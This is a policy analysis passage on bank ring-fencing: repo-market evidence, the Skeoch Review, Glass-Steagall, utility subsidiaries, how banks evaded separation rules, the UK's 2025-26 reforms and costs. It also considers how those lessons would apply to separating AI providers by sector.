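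Covid hit the ring-fenced and non-ring-fenced parts of every banking group at the same time. The episode therefore shows which banks lenders preferred in a crisis, but not whether ring-fencing would stop a collapsing investment bank from causing the retail bank in the same group to fail.

Banks could not get the discount by voluntarily setting up a domestic retail subsidiary. Erten and colleagues attribute this to a liquidity rule that requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. A ring-fenced bank must meet this requirement by itself, while other banks can count assets held elsewhere in their group. In a crisis, the group can send cash to its ring-fenced bank but cannot drain it. Without the law, a group could promise not to drain its retail bank, but lenders would have little reason to believe it, because a group close to failure would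 be strongly tempted to break the promise.

### A safer bank or an expected rescue

Lenders may charge a bank a low interest rate because they consider it safe or because they expect the government to rescue it. The second explanation is plausible here because the commission that proposed ring-fencing had called retail banking vital to the economy. Erten and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways.

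They first added measures of how risky each group was. One of these, the Z-score, is

Z = (average return on assets + capital as a share of assets) ÷ standard deviation of returns

A bank has a Z-score of 7 if its returns average 1 per cent with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, and its capital is worth 6 per cent of its assets. Its returns would have to fall seven standard deviations below average to wipe out its capital. Once the equation included the Z-score or a similar measure based on share prices, the ring-fencing discount disappeared. This suggests lenders were responding to a real reduction in risk.

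The second test used timing. Courts approved the banks' plans during 2018, so lenders who expected a rescue should have begun to offer lower rates then. In the most detailed comparisons, the discount appeared only after the rules took effect in January 2019. Finally, a bank that expects a rescue tends to take more risk, but ring-fenced groups charged 1.4 basis points more than other banks when they lent money. The researchers interpret this as caution.

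These tests make it less likely that an expected rescue explains the result, but they don't rule it out. Share prices can also reflect some expectation of government support, and lenders may not have trusted an implied promise until the law was in force. Only seven banking groups had to ring-fence at the time, so anything else that made those seven look safer in 2019 could be mistaken for an effect of the fence, however many loans are studied.

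Part of the improvement may also have come from higher capital, which a regulator could require without ring-fencing. Thanassoulis and colleagues report that the capital ratios of ring-fenced groups rose by 1.8 percentage points relative to other banks after the reform.

Erten and colleagues' data do not support their suggestion that ring-fencing could protect a bank from a run like the one that destroyed Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. Silicon Valley Bank lost money mainly on government-backed bonds, and a ring-fenced bank may hold government bonds too.

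### The Skeoch Review

Parliament had required an independent review of ring-fencing soon after the rules took effect, and the Treasury appointed a panel led by Sir Keith Skeoch. The Ring-fencing and Proprietary Trading Independent Review (2022), usually known as the Skeoch Review, concluded that ring-fencing had made UK retail banking more resilient and was worth keeping "at present".

The panel found that ring-fenced banks had plenty of capital and liquid assets. They were also easier to supervise, because they mostly take deposits and make mortgage and business loans, and their boards oversee only that business. But the panel could not measure how much of the improvement came from ring-fencing. Affected groups' main capital ratios had more than tripled since 2007, largely because of international rules that apply whether or not a bank is ring-fenced. The panel found no gain for banks that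 had never done much investment banking.

The Bank of England estimated that the expectation of government rescues was worth about £45 billion to the shareholders of UK banks in 2010 and less than £5 billion by the end of 2016, more than two years before ring-fencing was complete. The Bank and the main credit rating agencies attributed the fall chiefly to the resolution regime rather than to ring-fencing. This regime gives the Bank legal powers to take control of a failing bank over a weekend, make its investors bear the losses, and keep its essential services running.

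The resolution regime protects both the retail bank and the investment bank, which matters because both now provide services critical to the economy. In 2011, the ICB was thinking mostly of deposits, payments and overdrafts. Regulators have since added other services, such as derivatives, trade finance and the safekeeping of securities, many of which a ring-fenced bank is not allowed to provide. The original plan allowed the government to save the retail bank and let the investment bank go into insolvency, but the Bank of England told the panel that insolvency would probably not be a credible option for an investment bank that provides critical services.

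The panel therefore thought ring-fencing would help only in the narrow set of cases where the problem starts entirely outside the ring-fence. Buyers might then take over the unaffected retail bank more readily. If losses arose on both sides, the authorities would have to restructure both, and might even suspend parts of the ring-fence so that money could move where it was needed. The panel expected ring-fencing to matter less as resolution plans improved, and recommended a power to release banks from it if the authorities judged they could safely wind them up.

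The repo study is a partial answer to this. Most of the resolution regime was in place by 2015, so it cannot easily explain a discount that appeared in January 2019. Lenders seem to have thought the fence added at least a little protection.

The government has since taken a much stricter view of funding links between the two sides of the fence than of shared operational services, which other rules now cover. Some banks asked to move cheap retail funding across the fence without holding capital against the risk. HM Treasury refused in May 2026, saying this would make the two sides more dependent on each other and make it harder to keep core services going if one side failed.

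### Banks that were already separate

The crisis of 2007 to 2009, before the UK introduced ring-fencing, allows a rough comparison between specialised banks and those that combined retail and investment banking. Many specialised banks still failed. The Skeoch Review names four failed lenders that did no investment banking: Northern Rock, Bradford & Bingley, HBOS and the Dunfermline Building Society. Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns were specialised too, as investment banks without a large retail business.

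In the United States, the argument centred on the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which had separated commercial from investment banking until Congress partly repealed it in 1999. Some politicians blamed the repeal for the crisis, a view that McDonald (2016) disputes in a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Lehman could have existed in the same form under the old law. Combined banks also helped to contain the damage when JPMorgan Chase bought Bear Stearns and Bank of America bought Merrill Lynch, deals that a strict separation would have forbidden.

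However, a list of failures cannot show which kind of bank was safer without a count of the specialised and combined banks that survived. Researchers who have tried to make that comparison disagree. Erten and colleagues reviewed their studies and describe the debate as close to a stalemate. Some researchers find that a mix of businesses makes a bank more valuable, while others find that it adds risk.

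Supporters of ring-fencing reply that nobody expected it to stop a retail bank from making bad mortgages. The ICB proposed more capital for that. The fence was supposed to let the government protect deposits without supporting a whole banking group. At Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), the government had to support the whole group, and it invested about £45 billion.

RBS is the hardest case to interpret. The panel counted £17.7 billion of losses on credit trading between 2007 and 2010, £32.5 billion on loans, and £30.5 billion in write-downs of goodwill, which is the amount paid for an acquisition above the value of its identifiable assets. It concluded that investment banking alone had not caused RBS to fail. But the loan losses did not necessarily arise in the retail bank, because the global markets business, where most of the losses arose, also made loans. A ring-fence would have separated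 much of that lending from the retail bank, so the panel's figures probably understate the damage it would have kept away from ordinary depositors.

Lehman is a more serious problem for the reply, for a reason that has little to do with specialisation. The US authorities let the investment bank enter insolvency, which is what a ring-fence is meant to make possible. Panic spread through financial markets around the world, and governments had to support banks that did not share an owner with Lehman. These banks were legally separate from Lehman but still connected to it by loans, trades and fears.

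Switzerland had a chance to use this kind of separation in March 2023. The Skeoch Review describes how Credit Suisse had moved its domestic business into a separate company with its own capital and liquid assets, designed to survive the insolvency of the rest of the group. When the group ran into trouble, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS, the country's other large bank, to buy all of it instead of separating out the domestic company. That company might well have survived alone, but the sale left this untested.

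### Utilities that outlived their parents

Two American electricity companies are a clearer test, because in each case the parent went bankrupt and the ring-fenced subsidiary did not. Enron, an energy trading company, bought Portland General Electric in 1997. Oregon's regulator approved the purchase on several conditions, one of which barred Portland General from paying dividends to Enron if that would leave Portland General with too little equity. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after a huge accounting fraud. Portland General stayed out of bankruptcy, continued to supply its customers, and became independent in 2006.

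Oncor owns power lines in Texas. In 2007, private-equity investors bought its parent with a lot of borrowed money and renamed it Energy Future Holdings. They ring-fenced Oncor by giving it a majority of independent directors and no responsibility for the parent's debts, and outside investors later bought about a fifth of it. For the deal to be profitable, the parent's power stations needed high natural gas prices, but prices fell. Energy Future Holdings filed for bankruptcy in April 2014, while Oncor remained solvent and kept delivering electricity.

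The fences blocked the most obvious way for the failures to spread by stopping troubled parents from taking their subsidiaries' money or loading them with debt. But Portland General still faced possible claims for the Enron group's pensions and taxes, because US law can make every company in a group liable for them. UK law, however, prevents a ring-fenced bank from becoming liable for pension obligations elsewhere in its group.

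Two successes are too few to establish a success rate, and both companies had advantages that a bank lacks. Their customers could not easily leave, and regulators set prices that allowed them to cover their costs. A bank's depositors can withdraw their money within hours if they hear bad news about its parent, however strong the ring-fence. The causes of the two bankruptcies were also confined to the parents. Portland General had not taken part in Enron's accounting fraud, and Oncor charged for delivering electricity regardless of the price of gas. If Oncor had depended on high gas prices as its parent did, a limit on dividends would not have saved it.

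### Whether the conflicts behind Glass-Steagall were real

Separating two activities is worthwhile only if combining them would allow harm to spread. Congress passed Glass-Steagall partly to stop banks from diverting funds into speculation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Glass-Steagall Act*. Another reason was to prevent a conflict of interest. If a bank realised that a company it had lent to was in trouble, its securities arm could sell the company's bonds to the public. The company could then use the proceeds to repay the bank, which would shift the loss to the public.

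If banks did this often, the securities they sold should have performed worse than those sold by independent investment banks. Kroszner and Rajan (1994), in *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?*, compared the two groups for the years before the Act and found no evidence that the banks' securities did worse. Investors seem to have known about the conflict and allowed for it, which pushed banks towards selling high-quality securities. Michel (2016), in *The Glass–Steagall Act*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, adds that there is almost no evidence that banks with securities businesses were in worse financial condition than specialised ones.

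The two most notorious banks, National City and Chase, look very different from the average. *Prelude to Glass-Steagall*, a law review article, describes how they used misleading prospectuses and high-pressure tactics to sell risky foreign bonds to small investors, including their own depositors. Both also made unsound loans to support their securities affiliates. These accounts do not contradict Kroszner and Rajan, because an average over many banks can look healthy while two large ones behave badly. But for a legislator worried about the whole system, two large banks may matter more than the average.

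Separating securities sales from lending within a bank did have some value. Some banks of the period sold securities through an internal department, and others through an affiliate with its own capital. In *Organization Structure and Credibility* (1995), Kroszner and Rajan found that the departments handled securities that seemed to be of higher quality but received lower prices for them. Buyers apparently trusted a seller more when it was more separate from the lending business. Many banks switched to affiliates during the 1920s, and regulation does not appear to explain the change.

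Banks in the 1920s could earn trust by separating their businesses voluntarily, but UK banks a century later could not, because their lenders needed a different kind of assurance. A buyer of bonds can judge an affiliate by how its earlier bonds performed, but a repo lender needs to know that a group will not draw on its retail bank's cash in a crisis that may have no precedent. Only a law can make that promise believable in advance.

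When US regulators began letting banks back into the securities business through subsidiaries in 1987, researchers could look for the same conflict again. *Bank Underwriting of Debt Securities* reports no sign of it, even when a company issued bonds to repay the bank underwriting them. Comparisons of how many such bonds later defaulted are less reassuring. None of this research measures contagion directly, but National City and Chase illustrate the risk of separation that is mainly formal. Both already had separate affiliates, and the damage came through loans between the banks and those affiliates.

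### Applying this to AI

Every ring-fence that worked separated companies with the same owner. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a provider that serves both banks and hospitals. A law could require it to serve each sector through a separate subsidiary with its own money, staff and directors, and could limit what the subsidiaries owe each other and the parent. Portland General and Oncor survived their parents' bankruptcies, which suggests that such a subsidiary could too. This would disrupt the industry less than requiring a different provider for each sector, but it would not stop one company from running everything.

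Both utilities owned the equipment they needed. An AI subsidiary that rented its model and servers from its parent would be unable to serve its customers as soon as the parent closed. For the fence to be useful, the subsidiary would need its own copy of the model's weights, computers to run it on, and engineers who understood it. UK banking rules are instead moving towards more sharing of operational services across the fence, but the banks concerned must already have plans to keep those services running in a crisis.

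Harm from data is harder to cap than losses on loans. If a regulator caps a bank's loans to its sister company at 25 per cent of the bank's capital, the regulator knows the most the bank can lose on them. A cap on the number of messages between a bank's AI agents and a hospital's would not limit the harm in the same way, because one false record or malicious instruction can do serious damage. The liquidity rule is a better pattern to follow because it lets support into the protected bank while restricting what can leave. A hospital's agents could accept security warnings from other sectors but refuse instructions. The gateway would have to tell the two apart, and an attacker could disguise an instruction as a warning.

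The objection about critical services applies more strongly to AI than to banks. Skeoch's panel doubted that any government could save a retail bank and abandon the investment bank beside it. Governments could not make that kind of choice between sectors, since nobody would accept losing the electricity grid to protect the banks. Separation could still slow a failure and give the other sectors time to react, but the sector where it started would need its own means of recovery.

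Ring-fencing also does not reduce the exposures that banks share, and may increase them. UK mortgages make up more than 80 per cent of ring-fenced banks' lending, a higher share than in their groups as a whole, and research has found that the reform pushed these banks further towards mortgages. A collapse in house prices would affect every ring-fenced bank through its own loans, however strictly it was separated from the rest of its group. Similarly, a flaw in a foundation model would affect both a bank and a hospital that ran copies of it, even if they had separate owners, servers and budgets. Regulators rely on stress tests, closer supervision and extra capital to manage the shared mortgage risk, because ring-fencing does not protect against it.

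## How banks got around separation rules

Portland General and Oncor survived their parents' bankruptcies because their ring-fences were still intact when the parents failed. Bank separation rules have often weakened before or during a crisis. Banks persuaded regulators to interpret rules more loosely, moved business to places the rules did not cover, or obtained exemptions when markets panicked. In the UK, the government and regulators are now openly loosening ring-fencing. Most of this was legal, so stricter enforcement would not have prevented it.

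### Reading a rule more loosely

Section 20 of the Glass-Steagall Act allowed a bank to have a sister company, or affiliate, in the securities business if the company was not "engaged principally" in it, and Congress did not define "principally". In April 1987, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, let affiliates of Citicorp, J.P. Morgan and Bankers Trust underwrite some securities that the banks themselves could not, such as bonds backed by mortgages. This business could bring in no more than 5 per cent of an affiliate's revenue. The Fed's board approved the change by three votes to two, with its chairman, Paul Volcker, voting against. The securities industry sued, but an appeals court upheld the revenue limit in 1988.

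The Fed raised the limit to 10 per cent in 1989 and to 25 per cent in 1997. Over the same period it let the affiliates underwrite ordinary company bonds and shares, and it removed many of the barriers it had required between them and their banks.

The limit was also looser than it looked, because revenue from government bonds, which banks could already trade, counted towards the affiliate's total. An affiliate that earned $950 million from government bonds could earn another $50 million from the restricted business under the 5 per cent limit, $106 million under the 10 per cent limit and $317 million under the 25 per cent limit. If it wanted to earn more from the restricted business, its parent could move more government bond trading into the affiliate.

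In 1998, Citicorp merged with Travelers, an insurance group that owned a large investment bank. The law gave the new company, Citigroup, at least two years to sell the insurance businesses that a banking group could not keep. Before that deadline, in November 1999, Congress repealed Section 20 and allowed banks, securities firms and insurers to share an owner.

Some evidence supported the Fed. Studies of the bonds these affiliates sold found little sign of the conflicts of interest that had worried Congress in 1933, and each increase could look safe based on experience with the previous one. But there was no banking crisis on the scale of 2008 in those years, so that experience could not show how the combined groups would behave in one.

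### Moving business outside the perimeter

Before 2007, large banks set up separate companies, called off-balance-sheet vehicles, to hold mortgages, bonds and other debts. These vehicles borrowed short-term from investors to buy assets that would take years to pay out. The sponsoring bank earned fees, and because the assets did not appear on its balance sheet, it needed much less capital.

A bank that held $10 billion of ordinary company loans directly needed capital of 8 per cent, or $800 million. From 2004, a US bank could instead put the loans in a vehicle and promise to lend to it for up to a year if investors withdrew. The bank then needed only $80 million of capital, although it kept much of the risk.

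Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without Risk Transfer*, studied one common type of vehicle, which held about $1.3 trillion of assets. When investors stopped lending in 2007, the sponsoring banks bore most of the losses. Banks with less capital had made more use of the guarantees that reduced their capital requirements, so the risk was concentrated in the banks least able to absorb losses.

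In December 2007 Citigroup took back seven vehicles of another type, with about $49 billion of assets, although it had not promised to rescue them. HSBC had announced a similar rescue of two vehicles, with about $45 billion of assets, a few weeks earlier. A sponsor that let its vehicles fail would have found it harder to borrow from the same investors again. Regulators now use the term "step-in risk" for the risk that a bank will rescue a vehicle it has no contractual duty to support.

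Banks used these vehicles to avoid capital rules, not a ban on combining two activities, so they are an imperfect precedent for a separation law. Still, they show that legal separation may not stop contagion if the protected firm has a commercial reason to accept the other's losses. The limits on Oncor and Portland General mainly stopped a parent company from taking its subsidiary's money. A rule for sponsors would also have to stop them from giving their own money to the vehicles.

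Some firms avoid separation rules by limiting their size. Goldman Sachs stopped accepting new customers at Marcus, its UK savings business, in June 2020, when deposits were approaching the £25 billion threshold for ring-fencing. Limiting growth in this way is not necessarily harmful. But HM Treasury reports that ring-fenced banks have complained that smaller competitors can use retail deposits to fund investment banking while they cannot. The presence of firms just below the threshold became an argument for relaxing the rules on ring-fenced banks.

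### Exemptions in a crisis

Section 23A of the Federal Reserve Act limits a US bank's loans and certain other transactions with any one affiliate to 10 per cent of the bank's capital, and with all affiliates combined to 20 per cent. A bank with $100 billion of capital could lend up to $10 billion to its securities affiliate. Most such loans need collateral. After the 1999 repeal of parts of the Glass-Steagall Act, Section 23A was one of the main remaining barriers between insured deposits and the securities business.

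The Fed could grant exemptions that it judged to be in the public interest. On 20 August 2007, as credit markets froze, it allowed Citibank and Bank of America to lend up to $25 billion each, through their securities affiliates, to customers who needed cash. Under the ordinary limit, a bank would have needed $250 billion of capital to lend that much to one affiliate, far more than either had. In September 2008, on the weekend that Lehman Brothers collapsed, the Fed let banks in general finance securities held by their affiliates, under an exemption that lasted until October 2009.

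Omarova's *From Gramm-Leach-Bliley to Dodd-Frank* (2011) argued that the Fed's exemptions had defeated the purpose of Section 23A. The section was meant to stop banks from extending the benefit of government deposit protection to riskier businesses, but the exemptions let them do so when those businesses were in most danger.

The Fed had a reasonable case for granting the exemptions. The affiliates could quickly get cash to investors who could not borrow from the Fed directly, and refusing might have caused more failures, including among banks. But the same will be true in almost any severe crisis. A limit on contagion matters most when one part of a banking group is short of money, which is also when regulators have the most reason to suspend it. In 2010 Congress kept the power to grant exemptions but gave the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation a chance to object.

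The UK made a smaller exception in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary, SVB UK, was close to failure. SVB UK had about £6.7 billion of deposits, many of them from technology companies. HSBC's ring-fenced bank bought it for £1 on 13 March. To make the sale possible, the Treasury used emergency powers to exempt SVB UK from some of the ring-fencing rules and to let its new owner fund it more freely.

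HSBC's purchase of SVB UK protected depositors without public money, and SVB UK was tiny compared with HSBC. But the purchase still complicates the argument that modern powers to handle failing banks have made ring-fencing less necessary, because the authorities used those powers to arrange a sale that required an exception to the ring-fencing rules.

### The UK loosens its fence

The UK's changes since 2025 differ from the American exemptions in that the government has published its proposals, asked for comments and put the largest changes before Parliament. The law firm Linklaters considers the 2026 proposals a more far-reaching change of approach than earlier reforms.

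The first changes took effect on 4 February 2025, when the threshold for ring-fencing rose from £25 billion of core deposits to £35 billion. Part of this increase may have offset growth in deposits, since a threshold fixed in pounds covers more banks as deposits grow. If deposits had grown by 3.1 per cent a year since Parliament approved the £25 billion figure in 2014, the increase would have kept the rule's coverage about the same. HM Treasury now plans to review the figure every three years, starting in 2028.

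The same reforms exempted retail banks above the threshold if their trading assets are below 10 per cent of their main capital, unless they belong to a group that regulators consider important to the global financial system. This exemption reduces protection only slightly, because a bank that does almost no trading has little to separate.

#### An allowance for prohibited business

The largest proposal in the May 2026 review would let ring-fenced banks do some business that the regime otherwise prohibits, up to 10 per cent of each bank's credit-risk-weighted assets. These are loans and similar assets adjusted for risk, so a £100 million loan with a risk weight of 50 per cent counts as £50 million.

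The new business would itself count towards the total. If W is the risk-weighted total from a bank's existing business and A is the amount in the allowance, and all of it is credit risk, the rule is

A ≤ 0.1 × (W + A)

so A can be as much as one ninth of W. A bank with £90 billion of existing risk-weighted assets could add £10 billion, enough for £20 billion of loans at a 50 per cent weight. The government expects the allowance to support up to £80 billion of financing across all the banks.

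The government's main reason is that growing companies can need products their ring-fenced banks cannot offer. They must then move to the non-ring-fenced part of the same banking group or to another lender. That can cost more, because retail deposits were about 0.7 percentage points cheaper for banks than money from financial markets between 2010 and 2019. On a £10 million loan, the difference would add £70,000 a year if the bank passed it all on.

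A limit of this size would contain the damage from the new business fairly well. Suppose a bank's capital is 15 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, it uses the whole allowance, and every asset in the allowance has a risk weight of 100 per cent. If it lost a fifth of the money in the allowance, its capital would fall to about 13 per cent of risk-weighted assets, which would hurt the bank but not normally destroy it.

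The government's proposed way of measuring the limit is weaker. According to the HM Treasury consultation of July 2026, banks would average quarterly figures over 36 months, so that brief changes in their size would not put them in breach. But a bank of constant size that used 8 per cent for nine quarters could use 16 per cent for the next three and still average 10 per cent, even though contagion depends on what the bank holds on the day of the crisis. Existing limits on market risk might prevent such a peak, but the consultation also asks whether those limits would interfere with the allowance.

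The allowance would put the new business inside the protected bank, whereas the Fed's revenue limit applied to separate affiliates, and Section 23A restricted their transactions with the bank. However, the government has designed its allowance for lending to companies and infrastructure, and it would require banks to publish how they use it.

#### More products and more borrowers

Outside the allowance, ring-fenced banks could also sell customers more kinds of derivative, a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an exchange rate. The law now lists the permitted types, but the government would replace that list with a test based on international capital rules, which already impose an extra charge on the most exotic contracts. The banks could still use derivatives only to serve customers and manage their own risks, and the government's consultation suggests keeping the ban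 on contracts linked to cryptoassets.

Banks could also lend to more financial institutions. The government's own review accepts that links between such institutions are associated with more contagion, which is why the original regime restricted them. Each exception has a justification, but some are loosely defined. A vehicle set up to fund small businesses would qualify if at least half of its portfolio was in UK small businesses. A debt fund would qualify if a public body such as the British Business Bank held a stake of more than 10 per cent. This test would apply only when the public body made its commitment, so the fund could keep its exemption if the body later sold down its stake.

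Banks told the government that they had made limited use of an earlier exception to ring-fencing, the 2025 permission to invest in small companies, and all of them are well within its cap. This is mild evidence that ring-fencing was not the main obstacle to such investment, although the banks also blamed the permission's narrow conditions. The government proposes to merge the permission into the larger allowance.

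#### Shared services and shared money

The Bank of England proposed in July to delete the rules on shared services, including a near-total ban on ring-fenced banks receiving regular services from any part of their group except a dedicated service company. Linklaters' *PRA Proposes Deletion of Shared Services Rules* describes this as the most operationally significant change to ring-fencing since 2019. The ban has no exception for small matters. It has stopped groups from sharing property management and has kept junior lawyers from working for both the ring-fenced bank and the rest of the group. Over three years, the regulator had to process four requests to modify the rules.

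It argues that newer rules now do the same job. Banks must identify the services they cannot do without and write contracts that continue if another part of the group fails. A group company that provides a critical service must hold enough cash, or assets it can quickly turn into cash, to cover two months of its overheads. Payments between the two sides would still have to be on terms that unrelated companies would agree to.

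This works well against contagion through insolvency, since a retail bank does not need its own lawyers if its contract for legal services will survive the insolvency. It works less well for a shared AI system, because a contract cannot correct a flaw in the model. But the existing ban does not stop the two sides from sharing a model either, so deleting it would remove little protection against failures with a common cause.

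The government would not go as far as letting banking groups move retail funding across the ring-fence more freely. Some groups had said that their ring-fenced banks had more cash than they could use productively, while others feared that a change would undermine depositors' confidence in the ring-fence. The restriction on funding is the best-supported part of the regime, since evidence from the repo market suggests that lenders value ring-fenced banks' financial independence.

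#### Who decides next time

A less noticeable change in the Financial Services and Markets Bill may matter more in the long run. The bill would let the Treasury move much of the detail on prohibited activities from legislation into the regulator's rules. The regulator would no longer have to make a ring-fencing rule if it judged that other rules already served the purpose, and it could adapt more requirements for individual banks.

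The government says ministers and Parliament have to spend time on even small technical updates. It also says the law is still written on the assumption that a failed investment bank would enter insolvency, which is no longer the most likely outcome. Both points are fair, but the Fed raised its revenue limit from 5 to 25 per cent without a vote in Congress, and the bill would give a UK regulator more room to make similar changes. Parliament would have to approve the transfer of powers, and the core of the regime would stay in legislation.

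The reforms have opponents on both sides. In June the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, pledged to cut back the banking rules introduced after the financial crisis (Norman and Alencar, 2026, *Badenoch bids to wield axe on financial crisis banking regulation*). In July her party proposed an amendment to abolish ring-fencing. Its spokesperson argued that stronger capital rules and plans for failing banks now deal with the same risks, and that other major financial centres manage without UK-style ring-fencing (transcript in Westminster Brief's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026)). Another peer replied that abolition was a bad idea and that Skeoch's review, which a Conservative government had commissioned, had reached the same conclusion.

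Defenders of ring-fencing can also point out that the UK has never used its newer powers on a bank as large as Barclays or HSBC. Ring-fencing adds little if those powers work as planned, but it may be the only thing that keeps ordinary accounts open if they don't. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, argued against abolishing it in 2025.

Banks have a stronger incentive to keep lobbying against the ring-fence than depositors have to defend it. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, notes that most of the large UK banking groups favour major reform or removal. In April 2025, the heads of HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander UK asked the Chancellor to scrap the ring-fence, although Barclays did not join them. These banks pay for it every year and can measure the cost. Depositors benefit only in a crisis that may never come, and few know the ring-fence exists.

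None of the 2026 reforms had taken effect by the end of November. UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) shows that the bill reached the House of Commons from the Lords on 15 September and a committee of MPs was debating amendments on 26 November. The Treasury's consultation closed on 8 September and the Bank of England's on 14 October. Both intend to complete their changes in 2027, but the Treasury must wait for the bill to pass.

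### The same routes for AI

No law appears to separate AI systems by sector, so none has been evaded. But companies and users have got around other limits on AI, such as bans on customers in certain countries, licence conditions and merger control. The table distinguishes what has happened from what it suggests about a sector law.

| Route | Documented | Inference for a sector law |
|---|---|---|
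| Looser definitions | OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use | A regulator could gradually widen a permitted use |
| Resale through intermediaries | Barred customers reached Claude through resellers, according to Anthropic | One provider could serve every sector under other names |
| Shared cloud beneath separate brands | Anthropic rents computing centres from the maker of Grok | Separate providers could stop working together |
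| Licensing in place of a merger | Microsoft licensed Inflection's models and hired most of its staff | Separate providers could combine in all but name |
| Distilled models | Anthropic reported large-scale copying of Claude's abilities | A sector's "own" model could inherit another's flaws |
| Downloadable weights | Researchers linked to China's military used Meta's Llama | Anyone could carry a model across the line |
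| Crisis exemptions | Selected US organisations regained Mythos 5 early | A failed sector could borrow another sector's model |

Rules separating AI systems by sector could contain many terms as vague as "principally" in Glass-Steagall. If a law barred a provider from supplying a "health model" to banks, someone would have to decide whether a general model with some medical training counted as one. A limit on the share of a provider's revenue from a second sector would have the same weakness as the Fed's limit, since the provider could earn more in that sector by growing elsewhere. In the nearest documented case, OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its own policies in January 2024 but kept a ban on developing weapons. No regulator was involved, so the case shows only that restrictions by sector can be commercially inconvenient.

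#### Other names for the same model

Resale is already normal in the AI industry. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to other companies' models, and many smaller firms put their own brand on a model they rent. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's own models would be based on Google's Gemini models. These arrangements don't evade any rules, but they could make sectors look completely separate to a regulator who counted brands. If five sectors bought AI from five brands that relied on only three base models, at least two sectors would have to share a model.

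There is also direct evidence that customers use intermediaries to avoid a ban. Anthropic does not offer its models in China. In September 2025 it extended the restriction to companies mostly owned by firms in barred countries, because some of those firms had been getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. The following February it described resellers that ran large networks of fake accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting these customers as a threat, but it also had the account records.

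Employees can use AI systems meant for another sector without any company deciding that they should. In a survey that Microsoft published in October 2025, 71 per cent of UK employees said they had used AI tools at work that their employer had not approved. Microsoft sells approved tools, so it benefits from concern about unapproved ones. Still, a hospital could obey a separation law in all its contracts while its doctors used their phones to get advice from the banks' chatbot.

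A shared cloud is harder to detect than a shared model. Anthropic's reliance on computing centres owned by the maker of Grok resembles the banks' off-balance-sheet vehicles in one respect. In both cases, legally separate companies depended on the same resource, and an outsider would have had to see their contracts to know it.

#### Combining without a merger

In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, an AI company, and paid the company about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models. Inflection remained a separate company. Google made similar agreements with Character.AI that August and with Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, in July 2025. If a law required banks and hospitals to use different AI providers, two providers could make such a deal and combine their staff, methods and models while remaining separate companies.

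Regulators can treat a deal as a merger even if it isn't structured as one. In September 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection was a merger because Microsoft had acquired the team and its know-how, but cleared it because it saw little threat to competition. However, a competition authority checks whether customers will have fewer good choices, and two firms that serve different sectors may hardly compete. A merger between the hospitals' AI provider and the banks' AI provider could therefore be approved and still remove most of the independence that a separation law was meant to create.

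#### Copies that cross the line

A company could use distillation to train a model with new weights that learned much of its behaviour from a barred model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. The figures are Anthropic's own and do not measure how much the resulting models gained.

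Under a law separating AI systems by sector, the banks' provider might train its model on answers from the hospitals' model in the same way, perhaps without breaking any rule, and the banks' model might then pick up some of the hospital model's weaknesses.

Sector limits are even harder to enforce on models with downloadable weights, because users can run them without dealing with the provider. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted an early Llama model into a military tool. Days later, Meta relaxed the ban for US defence agencies and their contractors.

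But downloadable weights can also make separation more robust, because a hospital that runs its own copy of a model can keep using it if the provider fails or has to withdraw the product. A law that banned such copies to keep sectors apart could therefore make those sectors more dependent on a few online services.

#### Borrowing another sector's model

AI regulators could face pressure to grant something like the Section 23A exemptions if a sector lost its only approved model. Suppose the hospitals' model stopped working during an epidemic, while the banks' model was still available and reasonably good at medicine. A regulator would be under great pressure to let hospitals use the banks' model, and might be right to allow it. Hospitals and banks would then share a model at a time when unusual conditions were already making errors more likely.

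The nearest real case is the suspension of Mythos 5 in June 2026. The US government let selected organisations use the model again four days before it lifted the controls for everyone. The parallel is loose because the exception was to a security order, not a separation rule, but the case shows how quickly an exception can follow a ban when important users depend on the product.

The American exemption of September 2008 at least had an expiry date, which the Fed extended before letting the exemption lapse. An AI exemption could have one too, but by then the hospitals might have connected the banks' model to their patient records and retrained their staff. They could return to a separate model only if someone had kept it running.

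## What separation costs

UK banks have paid for separation every year since 2019, whether or not anything went wrong. Estimates of the cost from several organisations differ widely, partly because they include different things.

### The bill for ring-fencing

In 2011 the Independent Commission on Banking estimated that its proposals would cost UK banks between £4 billion and £7 billion a year before tax, according to TheBusinessDesk's *Vickers Report*. That figure covers the whole package, including higher capital requirements, so it is much too high for ring-fencing alone. HM Treasury's impact assessment, *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Bill* (2013), put the cost of ring-fencing at £1.5 billion to £4 billion a year, plus £0.5 billion to £3 billion to set it up.

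| Yearly cost, 2013 estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Extra capital | £1.3bn | £2.6bn |
| More expensive borrowing | £0.07bn | £0.89bn |
| Running separate operations | £0.15bn | £0.53bn |
| Total | £1.5bn | £4bn |

To produce these figures, the Treasury asked the large banks to model their balance sheets with and without a ring-fence. Each side of the fence would have to meet capital requirements by itself, so the groups would need about £16.4 billion more equity in total. The Treasury assumed this equity would cost between 8 and 16 per cent a year, which gives the £1.3 billion and £2.6 billion in the table. The cost of separate operations, including computer systems, made up only about a tenth of the low estimate and an eighth of the high one.

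That smaller item is the closest match for AI, since running banking and hospital systems separately would not require an AI provider to hold extra capital against financial losses.

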